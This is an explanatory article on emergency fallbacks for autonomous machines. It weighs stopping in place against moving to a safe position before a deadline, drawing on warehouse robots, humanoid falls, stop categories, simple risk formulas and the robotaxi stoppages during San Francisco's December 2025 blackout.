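# Emergency Fallback for Autonomous Systems: Stopping in Place or Moving to a Safe Position Before a Deadline

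## Halting, safe positions and the other terms of the question

An emergency fallback is what an autonomous machine is designed to do when it cannot or should not continue its work. Driverless cars, warehouse robots and walking robots have fallbacks. The most common fallback is to stop in place, which is comparatively easy to build, and a stationary machine will not run anyone over.

Stopping in place can still be the wrong thing to do. Suppose a fire breaks out in a warehouse and the alarm sounds while a robot is carrying a bin along the aisle that leads to the exit. The robot brakes and stays put. It has hit nobody and no part of it has failed, but it now blocks the exit for the people coming down the aisle behind it.

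Suppliers of such robots differ on what the robots should do in a fire. Magazino's *How to use the fire alarm in ARC*, a page from the manual for the company's TORU warehouse robots, describes a mode in which every robot in a zone finishes its current handling task, stops, and releases its drive brakes so that people can push it aside. The mode is not connected to the building's fire alarm. In *Five considerations for mobile robot safety*, Omron recommends connecting the building alarm to the robots so that they get out of people's way, but sees no general reason to take them out of the building. Eastern Lift Truck, which supplies robotic forklifts, bases its approach on the rule that human drivers must park clear of emergency exits and extinguishers in a fire. It offers to have the alarm send the whole fleet on a top-priority mission that follows the same rule. These sources describe products,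 not what happened in actual fires, so they do not show which supplier is right.

When should a machine stop where it is, and when should it move somewhere safer first? If it moves, how can its designers be confident that it will arrive in time? These questions also come up on public roads, where driverless cars have stopped in the way of fire engines.

### The basic terms

Normal operation is what a system does when no emergency has been declared, together with the goals it then pursues, such as delivering the bin or finishing the trip. Under SAE International's standard vocabulary for automated driving, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), normal operation includes responses to urgent, safety-critical events. A car that brakes sharply for a child is therefore still operating normally. A trigger is the event or message that ends normal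 operation and switches the system to its fallback.

SAE International uses the word "fallback" more narrowly than most people would. It reserves the term for the response to a system failure or to an exit from the operational design domain, meaning the conditions, such as road, weather and time of day, for which the system was designed. If a vehicle loses its main power and then its backup, the driving system may stop working, and a separate vehicle function may stop the car wherever it is. SAE International classes that last resort as a "failure mitigation strategy", not as fallback. For machines in general, it is more useful to define a fallback as any pre-planned behaviour that replaces normal operation.

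A halt, or freeze in everyday speech, is a fallback that stops the machine where it is. Halts differ in what they leave working afterwards. Robotics and Automation News' *Autonomous Mobile Robots Deliver on the Promise of Safer Operations* (2020) describes a robot with two warning zones. An obstacle in the orange zone brings it to a controlled stop, and it waits for the path to clear. An obstacle in the red zone triggers a rapid stop, which cuts the drive power. After a rapid stop, the robot cannot drive to the wall until its drive power is restored. The TORU's released brakes are a partial remedy, since people can then move the robot themselves.

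An emergency stop is a command, often given by a button, that overrides everything else and brings a machine to rest. Some controls with that name do not fit this definition. SAE International describes vehicles without driver's controls in which a passenger might pull an emergency stop lever. The lever triggers a fallback, but the driving system determines whether to pull over, for instance if there is a shoulder alongside, or stop in its path.

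A safe position is a place, chosen beforehand or found at the time, where the machine can stay without unacceptable risk to itself or others. The risk to others matters most in the warehouse, where the robot in the aisle may be in no danger itself. The deadline is the time after the trigger by which the machine must be in a safe position. A safe position is of little use without a deadline, because a robot that clears the aisle after ten minutes does not help people who needed the aisle in the first two.

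A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting there, has at least the required probability of reaching a safe position by the deadline without an accident. A robot can drift out of its recoverable states during ordinary work by going too far from any safe position, and nothing will look wrong until the alarm sounds.

### Faults, hazards and orders

An emergency may be a fault inside the machine, a hazard around it, or an order from someone with the authority to interrupt it. Each kind leaves the machine able to do different things.

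Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of planning methods, give a compact way of separating faults from hazards. They describe a vehicle by its state $x_k$ at time step $k$ (its position and speed, for example), the control input $u_k$, and a mode $\sigma_k$ that records a condition such as "tyre burst" or "view blocked". The vehicle moves, and observes, according to

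$$x_{k+1} = f_{\sigma_k}(x_k, u_k), \qquad y_k = h_{\sigma_k}(x_k),$$

where $y_k$ stands for its sensor readings. Each mode $\sigma$ also has its own set of safe states, $\mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{safe},\sigma}$.

A fault typically changes $f$ or $h$. After a tyre bursts, the same steering command produces a different movement; after a sensor fails, the vehicle has a poorer estimate of where it is. The safe places may stay the same while the set of places the vehicle can reach shrinks. A hazard can instead shrink the set of safe states. When something hides part of the road, the vehicle steers and brakes as well as before ($f_{\mathrm{blocked}} = f_{\mathrm{clear}}$), but somebody may be about to step out, so fewer states are safe ($\mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{safe,blocked}} \subset \mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{safe,clear}}$).

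The warehouse fire is a hazard of this sort. The robot's motors, map and battery all work, but the aisle is no longer an acceptable place to stand. Halting there leaves the robot's working abilities unused. It may soon lose them, since heat or a power cut can turn a hazard into a fault, and this is one reason for setting a deadline.

Faults also differ in whether they impair a vehicle's ability to move or its ability to sense its surroundings. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society compares a car whose driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic with one that loses critical sensors when it hits a deer. Both may end up stopped in a live traffic lane. The first may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, while the second could drive there if its software could tell whether the way was clear. More redundant sensors might have allowed the second car to reach the shoulder but would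 not have helped the first.

An order fits neither half of the scheme that Zheng and colleagues use, because it need not involve damage to the machine, and the machine's own sensors may detect no danger. The response depends on whether the message arrives, whether it is genuine, and whether it specifies a halt or a move. The European Union's Machinery Regulation deals with some of this. It requires remote-controlled machinery to respond only to signals from the intended control units. The remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery may only stop it, start it, or move it to "a safe position and a safe state", and only when the supervisor can see, directly or indirectly, the area where the machine moves and works, and when its protective devices are operational. The European Patent Office's *System for evacuating one or more mobile robots* (2021) covers an evacuation command on which robots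 leave a confined area for a location outside it, though a patent does not prove that anyone has built the system.

Designers do not always distinguish a halt that someone orders from one caused by a fault. A TORU enters its fire alarm mode when somebody presses the button, but also when it has been without a network connection for several minutes, even though it can still receive instructions only in the first case. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, the system detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal comes within a set time. This is reasonable for a machine that cannot steer without its remote driver, but less obviously right for a robot that steers itself.

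### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational design

Engineers have an older vocabulary for faults, but they have used it rather loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found many papers on automated driving that used these terms without defining them, and others whose definitions conflicted. They propose classifying a system with a given combination of faults $f$ by whether it can stay in a safe state, whether it still performs its function, and how well. They write $o(f) = 1$ if the system is safe and still working, $0$ if it is safe but has stopped working, and $-1$ otherwise. They then compare the available performance $p_a(f)$ with the nominal performance $p_{\mathrm{nom}}$ that a fault-free system should provide.

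| Term | Behaviour with faults $f$ | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Keeps working at full performance | $o(f)=1$, $p_a(f) \geq p_{\mathrm{nom}}$ |
| Fail-degraded | Keeps working at reduced performance | $o(f)=1$, $p_a(f) < p_{\mathrm{nom}}$ |
| Fail-safe | Stops working and goes to a defined, safe condition | $o(f)=0$ |
| Fail-unsafe | Cannot maintain a safe state | $o(f)=-1$ |

A car engine's "limp home" mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly, is fail-degraded.

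Each label applies to a particular combination of faults at a particular level of the machine. Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with an electronic steering system that has two motors, A and B. Motor A develops a fault and applies no torque. Motor A by itself is fail-safe. If motor B can supply all the torque the steering requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply less than that, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded.

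A machine that abandons its work and drives to a safe position is fail-safe as a whole, but its drive, its steering and enough of its sensing must be fail-operational or fail-degraded until it arrives. Halting requires much less, and a wheeled machine can often do it with little more than brakes.

Stolte and colleagues describe one way to meet the higher demand, the Safe Halt system from the German research project UNICAR*agil*. While the main driving software is working, it produces an emergency path alongside the normal one and sets a maximum speed for each part of the emergency path. If the software then fails, Safe Halt drives the car along the emergency path before stopping it, adjusting the speed using a separate obstacle detector. The car is then still fail-safe, even though its main software is fail-unsafe.

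The scheme does not cover some hazards because it assumes that a system without faults can always maintain a safe state. A fault-free robot beside a fire is a counterexample, and none of the labels in the table describes it.

### Safe states and minimal risk conditions

Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". This definition depends on a risk threshold, below which people accept the risk and above which the system is unsafe. Driving standards more often use the term "minimal risk condition", which is less demanding than a safe state, although it sounds at least as strict.

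SAE International defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the driving system may bring a vehicle after the fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not" continue. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives a similar definition. It calls the movement that leads to the condition the minimal risk manoeuvre, and it refers to reducing the risk of "a collision or other loss". The words "or other loss", added in March 2022, are useful here because a blocked escape route is a loss without a collision. However, BSI's definition covers only trips that "cannot" continue, so SAE International's "should not" better fits a sound vehicle that ought to stop because of a fire or an order.

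Both definitions refer to reducing risk but set no threshold. BSI's first version, from January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but by June the wording had become "reduce". A car that has lost its sensors and stops in the fast lane of a motorway has probably reduced its risk compared with driving on blind, but the remaining risk may still be far more than anyone would accept. Stolte and colleagues conclude that the risk in a minimal risk condition may exceed the accepted level, in which case the condition is not a safe state. The drafters of international standards have not agreed on this. ISO/DIS 21448, a draft that Stolte and colleagues examined, treats a minimal risk condition and a safe state as the same thing, while ISO/TR 4804, a technical report, separates them.

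Some evidence suggests that the gap is real. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by several of the same researchers on remotely driven cars. They simulated a car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it, and they varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time. Under their assumptions, the straight-line stop could count as unsafe.

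BSI gives two examples of a minimal risk condition. An automated vehicle on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. A low-speed shuttle in a town, with damage to its forward lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), might stop immediately. BSI attributes the difference to where the vehicle operates and why it has to stop. Presumably the shuttle's low speed also makes a sudden stop less dangerous, and the lidar damage makes it harder to find a safer place. ASN's *Systèmes de transport intelligents*, a standard in the catalogue of Senegal's standards association, sorts such manoeuvres into classes, of which the straight-line stop and the stop in lane are the simplest. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed United Nations guidance explains that the requirements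 set out when a vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is.

This much latitude creates a logical problem, which the Stanford post describes. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state a driving system can still attain, then a system that can only stop in its lane always attains one, and no design can fail the test. The post proposes separating the attainable condition from the expected one, which is what a working driving system should achieve given the state of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. After the driveshaft breaks, both may be a stop in the traffic lane. After the collision with the deer, the attainable condition may be the lane while the expected one is still the shoulder, and the driving system has failed, excusably or not. As the post notes, it is hard to say where the driving system ends and the rest of the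 vehicle begins, since a brake actuator could belong to either. The distinction still applies well to the robot in the aisle. If its software can only brake, the aisle is its attainable condition, but that is no reason to call the aisle a safe position.

### A warehouse with twelve robots

In a hypothetical warehouse, twelve mobile robots travel at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. One aisle is an escape route for people. A single doorway leads to a holding area where the robots can stand out of everyone's way, and the deadline is 60 seconds after the trigger. In that time, a robot at full speed would cover 90 metres if it didn't have to slow down for turns, queues or people in its path.

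In the terms above, normal operation is moving goods, the holding area is the safe position, and a robot that brakes and stays in the aisle has halted. A robot stranded in the doorway would block every robot behind it and, if the doorway has a fire door, hold that door open. The daily checks in the University of Greenwich's *Fire warden aide-memoire* (2026) include making sure that escape routes are clear and that nothing is propping fire doors open.

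The trigger could be any of the three kinds of emergency. In a fire, all twelve robots can move and must not stay in the aisle. If a warden orders them out through the control software, all twelve can move if the network carries the message. If one robot's drive motor fails in the aisle, the other eleven are unaffected, but that one can only halt. Whether people can get past it may depend on whether its brakes let them push it.

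## When stopping in place is safe and when it is not

There is a good argument for halting even the warehouse robots that can still drive. A stationary robot carries little energy, behaves predictably, and needs no working sensors, and engineers can test and certify a stop more easily than a journey. These premises are largely true, but they justify halting only if the robot is also safe where it stops, an assumption that usually goes unstated.

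### The argument for halting

An object of mass $M$ moving at speed $v$ has kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}Mv^2$. A 300 kg warehouse robot travelling at 1.5 m/s carries about 340 joules, and at twice the speed it would carry four times as much. Stopping removes this energy, but the robot may still hold energy of other kinds. A 20 kg bin on a lift 2 metres above the floor would release about 390 joules if it fell, more than the robot carried while driving. The safety of stopping in place therefore also depends on the brakes and supports that hold up the robot's load.

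Predictability matters because people can walk round a stationary robot without guessing where it will go next. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the American company Agility Robotics has given its Digit 5 robot lights and sounds that warn people when it is about to move. However, a machine is less predictable while it is still stopping. When a car brakes hard, the driver behind has very little time to predict what it will do, which is why the straight-line stop that Brettin and colleagues simulated could count as unsafe.

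An automated car can make an emergency stop without working sensors. In *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver*, Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues (2020) describe a last-resort system that works after every electronic component has failed. While the electronics work, a computer adjusts a hydraulic valve every 0.25 seconds, choosing the braking strength that would be best if the electronics failed before the next adjustment. If they do fail, stored hydraulic pressure flows through the valve to the brakes. The car then brakes "blindly" at the preset strength, while a moderate force holds the steering wheel at its current angle. Researchers in Karlsruhe built a hydraulic prototype in a Volkswagen Golf.

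If the car is travelling at speed $v_0$, the failure comes $t_{\mathrm{fail}}$ seconds after the last adjustment, and the brakes slow the car at a rate $a$, it stops after a distance

$$s = v_0 t_{\mathrm{fail}} + \frac{v_0^2}{2a}.$$

Duerr and colleagues consider braking settings from 1 m/s² to 9 m/s². At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the gentlest setting gives a braking distance of 200 metres and the strongest gives 22 metres. The failure could come at any point within the quarter of a second, so the stopping point for each setting is uncertain by 5 metres. The computer chooses the setting with the lowest expected penalty over the whole range of possible stopping points. With a car close behind and a junction ahead, for example, it should brake gently enough for the driver behind to react but hard enough to stop before the junction. The penalty can also cover places where the car should not stop, such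 as railway tracks.

The system is blind only after its sensors fail, so a good blind stop depends on what they detected just before the failure. Designers who build a brake to avoid stopping on railway tracks have already accepted that some stopping places are worse than others.

The remaining premise, that a stop is simple to test and certify, explains why many designs put stopping first. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes a controller that checks each action against the robot's fixed limits, such as its stopping distance. If no proposed action passes, the robot tries these fallbacks in order: stop safely, back up to an earlier position, look for a new plan, and ask a human to take over. The stop comes first because engineers can verify the braking manoeuvre offline for every state in which the robot is meant to operate. They could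 not do the same for every trip to a holding area, because each trip depends on the starting point, the route and anyone in the way.

Stopping in place needs thorough testing because it can interrupt a machine at any point in a task. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a physical action midway can create risks, and recommends interrupting robots at random moments and comparing their behaviour with an approved plan. Zhong and colleagues' guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the robot and its free space, and they say it does not cover hazards outside the model. They add that a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is not useful, so developers should report how often it falls back as well as how often it collides.

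### The premise left out

All four premises concern the machine or the work of its designers. They justify halting only if staying still is also low-risk for everyone for as long as the emergency lasts. This is often true. For example, a robot that stops in a wide, empty storage area because of a network fault can safely stay there all afternoon. But the assumption fails if the machine obstructs people, the hazard reaches the machine, or the machine cannot hold still.

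Like the robot in the escape aisle, a driverless car that stops in place can obstruct others. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, report two cases from San Francisco. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the middle of a street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees moved them by hand. That September, a robotaxi halted on streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. Together the passengers lost more than 16 hours, and the total would have kept growing until someone moved the car. In 2025, driverless cars also stopped in traffic when a blackout put out the city's traffic lights.

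None of the 2022 incidents directly injured anyone, but Thieme and colleagues argue that similar behaviour could directly injure people elsewhere. They conclude that "a simple 'stop' operation is not always the safest" way to fail, and suggest that the robotaxis might have caused less disruption by finding a parking space first. They also note that a crash between empty driverless cars might hurt nobody directly but still keep people from leaving a dangerous area or reaching a hospital.

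A hazard can also reach a stopped machine that is in nobody's way. A warehouse robot parked beside a fire may be cheap to replace, but its battery can ignite and make the fire worse. A driverless car that stops in the path of a wildfire or flood may have passengers inside, and the risk grows the longer it stays there. Railways have long dealt with a similar problem, since it is often safer for a burning train to leave a tunnel than to stop in it.

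### Machines that cannot hold still

An aeroplane has to keep moving through the air to stay up, so it cannot stop in place. The closest it can come is circling, which uses fuel. A drone with several rotors can hover, but only with power and working controls. Its motors have to support its full weight the whole time, so cutting them makes it fall.

A drone that loses its radio link typically hovers, lands where it is, or returns to its take-off point. Hovering suits a brief interruption because it gives the link time to come back. Landing ends the flight quickly but is unsafe if the drone is above somewhere unsuitable, such as a motorway, a lake or a crowd. Returning usually brings the drone to a place that somebody has already checked, but it must be able to determine its position and avoid obstacles on the way.

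A system that stops in place for too long may lose the chance to reach a safer position. Suppose a drone has 12 minutes of battery left and needs 4 minutes to fly home. It can hover for at most 8 minutes, or less if it keeps a reserve for wind. After that, it can no longer reach home, its safest landing place, and has to land somewhere nearby.

Humanoid robots have a similar problem on the ground. Sun, Pan and colleagues explain in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) that cutting power to a humanoid inevitably makes it fall. Its feet can push against the floor but cannot pull on it, and no motor directly controls the tilt of its body. To stay upright, it constantly adjusts the forces under its feet and takes a step when that isn't enough.

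A simple model shows how quickly it falls. Treat the robot as a light pole with all its weight at a height $l$ above the floor, leaning at a small angle $\theta_0$ from the vertical. Without any correction, and with $g$ for the acceleration due to gravity, the lean grows as

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt{l/g}}\right).$$

For $l = 0.8$ metres, $\sqrt{l/g}$ is about 0.29 seconds, so a lean of one degree grows to about 17 degrees within a second. A real robot may collapse sooner because its knees and hips also go slack.

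Locking the joints would not solve this for a walking robot. In the same model, a robot moving forward at speed $v$ can stop without another step only if the point $v\sqrt{l/g}$ ahead of its centre of mass is over its feet. At 1 m/s that point is 29 centimetres ahead, probably beyond its toes, so the robot would have to step forward to stop.

A humanoid robot can injure people by falling on them. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group at the engineering association IEEE, give an average height of 163 cm and weight of 66 kg for current humanoids. They warn that such a robot could trap a small child or an elderly person underneath it. At 1.5 m/s, a 66 kg robot has about 74 joules of kinetic energy. If its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres in a fall, it releases about 450 joules. Stopping the robot therefore leaves most of the dangerous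 energy in place, because it can still fall.

Agility's newest robot, Digit 5, reduces this energy by sitting down. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, quotes the company as saying that the robot responds to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". The company's promotional video shows it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. In a lower position, the robot has less far to fall and may need no power to stay there, but it can still block an aisle.

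### Stop categories and the missing standard

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. The usual scheme comes from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises it for users of the company's robot arms.

| Stop category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate removal of power | Off |
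| 1 | Controlled stop under power | Off once the machine has stopped |
| 2 | Controlled stop under power | On |

The choice of stop category should depend on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*. *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, says that categories 0 and 1 are suitable for shutting down in danger, while category 2 is only for changing operating modes.

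For a wheeled robot on a level floor, all three stop categories have much the same result. A humanoid falls in a category 0 stop. Category 1 works only if, before the power goes off, the robot reaches a posture it can hold without power. Category 2 would let it stand and keep its balance, but according to wenglor, category 2 is not an acceptable response to danger.

Agility chose category 1 for an earlier version of Digit. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, pressing the emergency stop leaves the motors powered until the robot can stop gently without falling over. Sun and colleagues trained a monitor to predict whether their fallback stop will succeed. That stop ends with the robot standing on both feet with its arms raised. If the motors have to keep working to hold that pose, the stop fits category 2 better than category 1, and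 the robot is safe from falling only while its battery lasts.

Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quotes Melonee Wise, speaking as Agility's chief product officer, as telling a trade audience that humanoids lacked even the "easy big red button" that stops a robot. Existing standards do not fully cover humanoids either. A proposal for a new standard, circulated by the British trade association MTA, explains that ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover robots in industrial settings. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* adds that the drafters of ISO 10218 intended it mainly for arms bolted to the floor.

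The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing ISO 25785-1 to replace this patchwork. By mid-2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, at which national bodies comment on the text. ISO says it covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, regardless of how many legs or wheels they have. A second part will cover integrating these robots into workplaces. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

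Even then, the standard will not cover airborne robots or road vehicles, and it will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, so a humanoid in a shop or a home would need other rules.

### Why moving may be worse

Even when stopping in place has drawbacks, moving is not always the better choice. To reach a safe position, a robot must know where it is, detect people in its path, steer, and have enough power for the trip. The emergency may have made any of these impossible. Smoke can obscure cameras and laser sensors, and a power cut can take down the wireless network that the robots depend on for directions. Even a fully working robot would have to drive through people hurrying towards the exit, in conditions it may never have met in normal operation.

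A machine can also misjudge what has happened to it. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco tried to pull over after a collision and dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it. Stopping in the lane would have been safer.

Designers can prepare part of the fallback in advance. The Safe Halt system that Stolte and colleagues describe stores an emergency path while the main software is still working, and the hydraulic brake stores a braking strength. Both rely on recent information, which is probably good enough for a few seconds of travel. A robot that needs a minute to cross a busy warehouse has to keep sensing on the way, because the people it detected at the start will have moved.

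### Comparing the two risks

A rough calculation helps to show when each response is better. Let $h$ be the harm per minute from staying put, and $D$ the length of the emergency in minutes. A machine that halts causes harm of $hD$ in total. A machine that moves needs $t$ minutes to reach safety, and it may do as much harm per minute during that time as it would by staying. It also has a chance $q$ of causing an accident, with harm $m$. Moving is better if

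$$ht + qm < hD, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad qm < h(D-t).$$

If $h = 0.02$, $D = 30$, $t = 1$ and $m = 10$, with harm in any unit, an accident is as bad as 500 minutes of staying put. The right-hand side is $0.02 \times 29 = 0.58$. If the chance of an accident is 0.01, the left-hand side is 0.1 and the machine should move. If the chance is 0.1, the left-hand side is 1.0 and it should halt. Moving and halting are equally good at $q = 0.058$, or about one accident in 17 attempts.

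The length of the emergency matters just as much. If the chance of an accident is 0.01, moving is worthwhile only if the emergency lasts more than 6 minutes, and this threshold rises to 51 minutes if the chance is 0.1.

False alarms therefore affect whether the machine should move. Suppose that nine alarms in ten end after 2 minutes and the tenth lasts 30. Moving then saves an average of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 29 = 3.8$ minutes of harm, which reduces the expected loss by 0.076. This is less than the expected loss of 0.1 from moving, even at the lower accident rate, so the machine should now halt. It could also wait for confirmation that the alarm is real, if that leaves enough time to get away.

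Moving slowly can be better than halting even when moving at full speed is not. At half speed, the robot takes 2 minutes to reach safety but has a quarter of the kinetic energy. If the harm of an accident falls in proportion to the energy, $m$ becomes 2.5. Even with a 0.1 chance of an accident, the left-hand side is then 0.25 and the right-hand side is 0.56, so moving slowly is better than halting.

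The inequality assumes that the safe position is harmless and that halting cannot cause an accident. The second assumption is wrong for a humanoid that might fall. If halting has a chance $q_s$ of causing an accident with harm $m_s$, the right-hand side should include an additional $q_s m_s$. A robot may also get stuck on the way in a worse place than the one it left, such as the only doorway to the holding area, so $q$ and $m$ should cover that too.

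The harm per minute of staying in place also usually changes over time. If people need the aisle only for the first 2 minutes, a robot that takes 3 minutes to leave it takes on the risk of moving without preventing any harm. If a fire is spreading towards the robot, staying in place does little harm at first and a great deal later.

Of the five quantities, $t$ is the easiest to measure, since a warehouse can time its robots in a drill. Engineers can estimate $m$ roughly from the robot's weight and speed. Nobody knows $D$ when the alarm sounds, though records of past alarms would help estimate it. The value of $h$ depends on who is about to come down the aisle and could be zero or very large.

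The chance of an accident, $q$, is hard to estimate for a different reason. Trials would have to reproduce the smoke, the crowd and the failing network, because an accident rate from an ordinary working day is likely to be too low. The number of trials is manageable, since fifty-one in a row without an accident would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that $q$ is below the break-even value of 0.058.

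## Driverless cars that stopped in emergencies

Driverless cars offer more evidence about stopping in emergencies than any other autonomous machine because they stop in public. In the largest recorded case, a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left robotaxis stopped in junctions across the city.

### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut began with a fire at a substation. Fortune (2025) reports that 130,000 homes and businesses lost electricity, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark along major roads.

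Waymo, which runs the city's largest robotaxi service, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that a car may occasionally ask remote staff to confirm its choice before it crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up and some waited a long time for an answer. Some cars stopped short of the junction with their hazard lights blinking, according to Fortune, and others stopped in the middle of it, so drivers had to swerve around them.

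At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from reaching an active fire on Grant Avenue. He kept texting for three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Shortly after 7 p.m., Waymo announced that it had suspended its service, Mission Local (2025) reported. It told the cars to pull over and park so it could bring them back to its depots in waves. The fleet was on the road again by Sunday afternoon.

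SFCTA, the county transport authority, puts the number of robotaxis that stalled during the December power outage at more than 1,500. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stop at several junctions, so if both figures come from the same data, fewer than 1,500 cars may have been involved. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually, which suggests that most of the others drove on or parked by themselves.

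Even so, SFCTA found that at least three cars directly hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Waymo's figures of 1,600 long stoppages and 7,000 crossings give a rough rate of one long stoppage for every four or five dark signals crossed. Such rates are rarely available for this kind of incident. The true rate at dark signals was probably lower, because some cars must have been stuck in ordinary traffic jams. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. Police had to direct traffic at some junctions.

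### How a request became a halt

Remote help works well when cars need it at different times. A power cut makes many of them need it at once. Suppose that $\lambda$ requests arrive per minute, and that $c$ members of staff each take $s$ minutes to answer one. They can answer $c/s$ requests per minute. If more than that arrive, the queue grows, and after $T$ minutes a new request has to wait for roughly

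$$w = \left(\frac{\lambda s}{c} - 1\right)T.$$

In an invented example, a team of 40 staff who each take half a minute per request can answer 80 requests per minute. If 60 requests arrive per minute, the wait is negligible. If 100 arrive per minute, a request made after half an hour at that rate waits seven and a half minutes. A moderate rise in demand can therefore turn a car's short pause into a long obstruction.

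The cars were not broken, and in SAE International's terms a car that pauses at a dark signal is arguably still in normal operation. Asking a person for advice is cautious if the answer comes in a few seconds. If no answer comes, the car has in effect halted in a place that nobody chose for stopping. A designer could prevent this by setting a deadline for the answer. For example, the car could request advice before it enters a junction, and pull over before the junction if no answer arrives within 30 seconds.

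Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It says it set up the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders, more than 25,000 of whom it had already trained.

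This should help in the next power cut. It may help less in an earthquake or a flood, when the whole fleet could send a different set of requests at once. One drawback is that cars sending fewer requests rely more on their own decisions at junctions without working lights. Waymo had presumably introduced the checks because those decisions were sometimes wrong.

The later order to pull over and park is closer to the fallback the warehouse robots need. Most of the cars could still drive, and the company got them out of the way more than an hour after the mayor's first text about the fire engine.

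### Eleven reports of stopping and moving

The blackout was the largest such case, but there had been many before it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) lists in a table eleven reports about driverless vehicles from news stories, public hearings, a court case and city agencies. The paper sorts them by whether perception, planning or control failed, but sorting them by what the vehicle did is more useful for deciding between stopping and moving.

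| Year of source | What happened | What the vehicle did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Police pulled over a car without headlights, and it moved forward when the officer walked away | Moved |
| 2023 | Robotaxis repeatedly stopped in traffic lanes, blocking buses and streetcars | Stopped |
| 2023 | About ten robotaxis stopped at once in North Beach, San Francisco | Stopped |
| 2024 | Cars stopped suddenly, impeding traffic and causing accidents | Stopped |
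| 2024 | A car blocked emergency vehicles responding to a mass shooting | Stopped |
| 2024 | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires | Moved |
| 2024 | A car drove away from police officers during a vehicle stop | Moved |
| 2024 | A car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit | Moved |
| 2024 | Several cars pulled over in severe weather in Austin, Texas, and partly blocked traffic | Moved to a bad position |
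| 2025 | A food delivery robot blocked a fire engine | Stopped |
| 2026 | A car stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin and blocked an ambulance | Stopped |

The clearest example is from Austin in 2026, after a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. A robotaxi stalled in the middle of the road near the scene, blocking an ambulance until first responders steered it away. The car did not hit anybody, so a safety record that counts only collisions would omit the incident.

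In North Beach, the robotaxis stopped close together in the traffic lanes and could not move. Because the streets there are narrow, the cars closed off part of the neighbourhood. Ten stopped cars can be more disruptive in one small area than spread across ten districts, because together they can block every way round. The cars belonged to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise said at the time that a music festival had overloaded the wireless network.

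The cars that pulled over in bad weather did what many critics of halting recommend, but they still got in the way, including by blocking a ramp. A fallback that moves the car works well only if it chooses a good place to stop.

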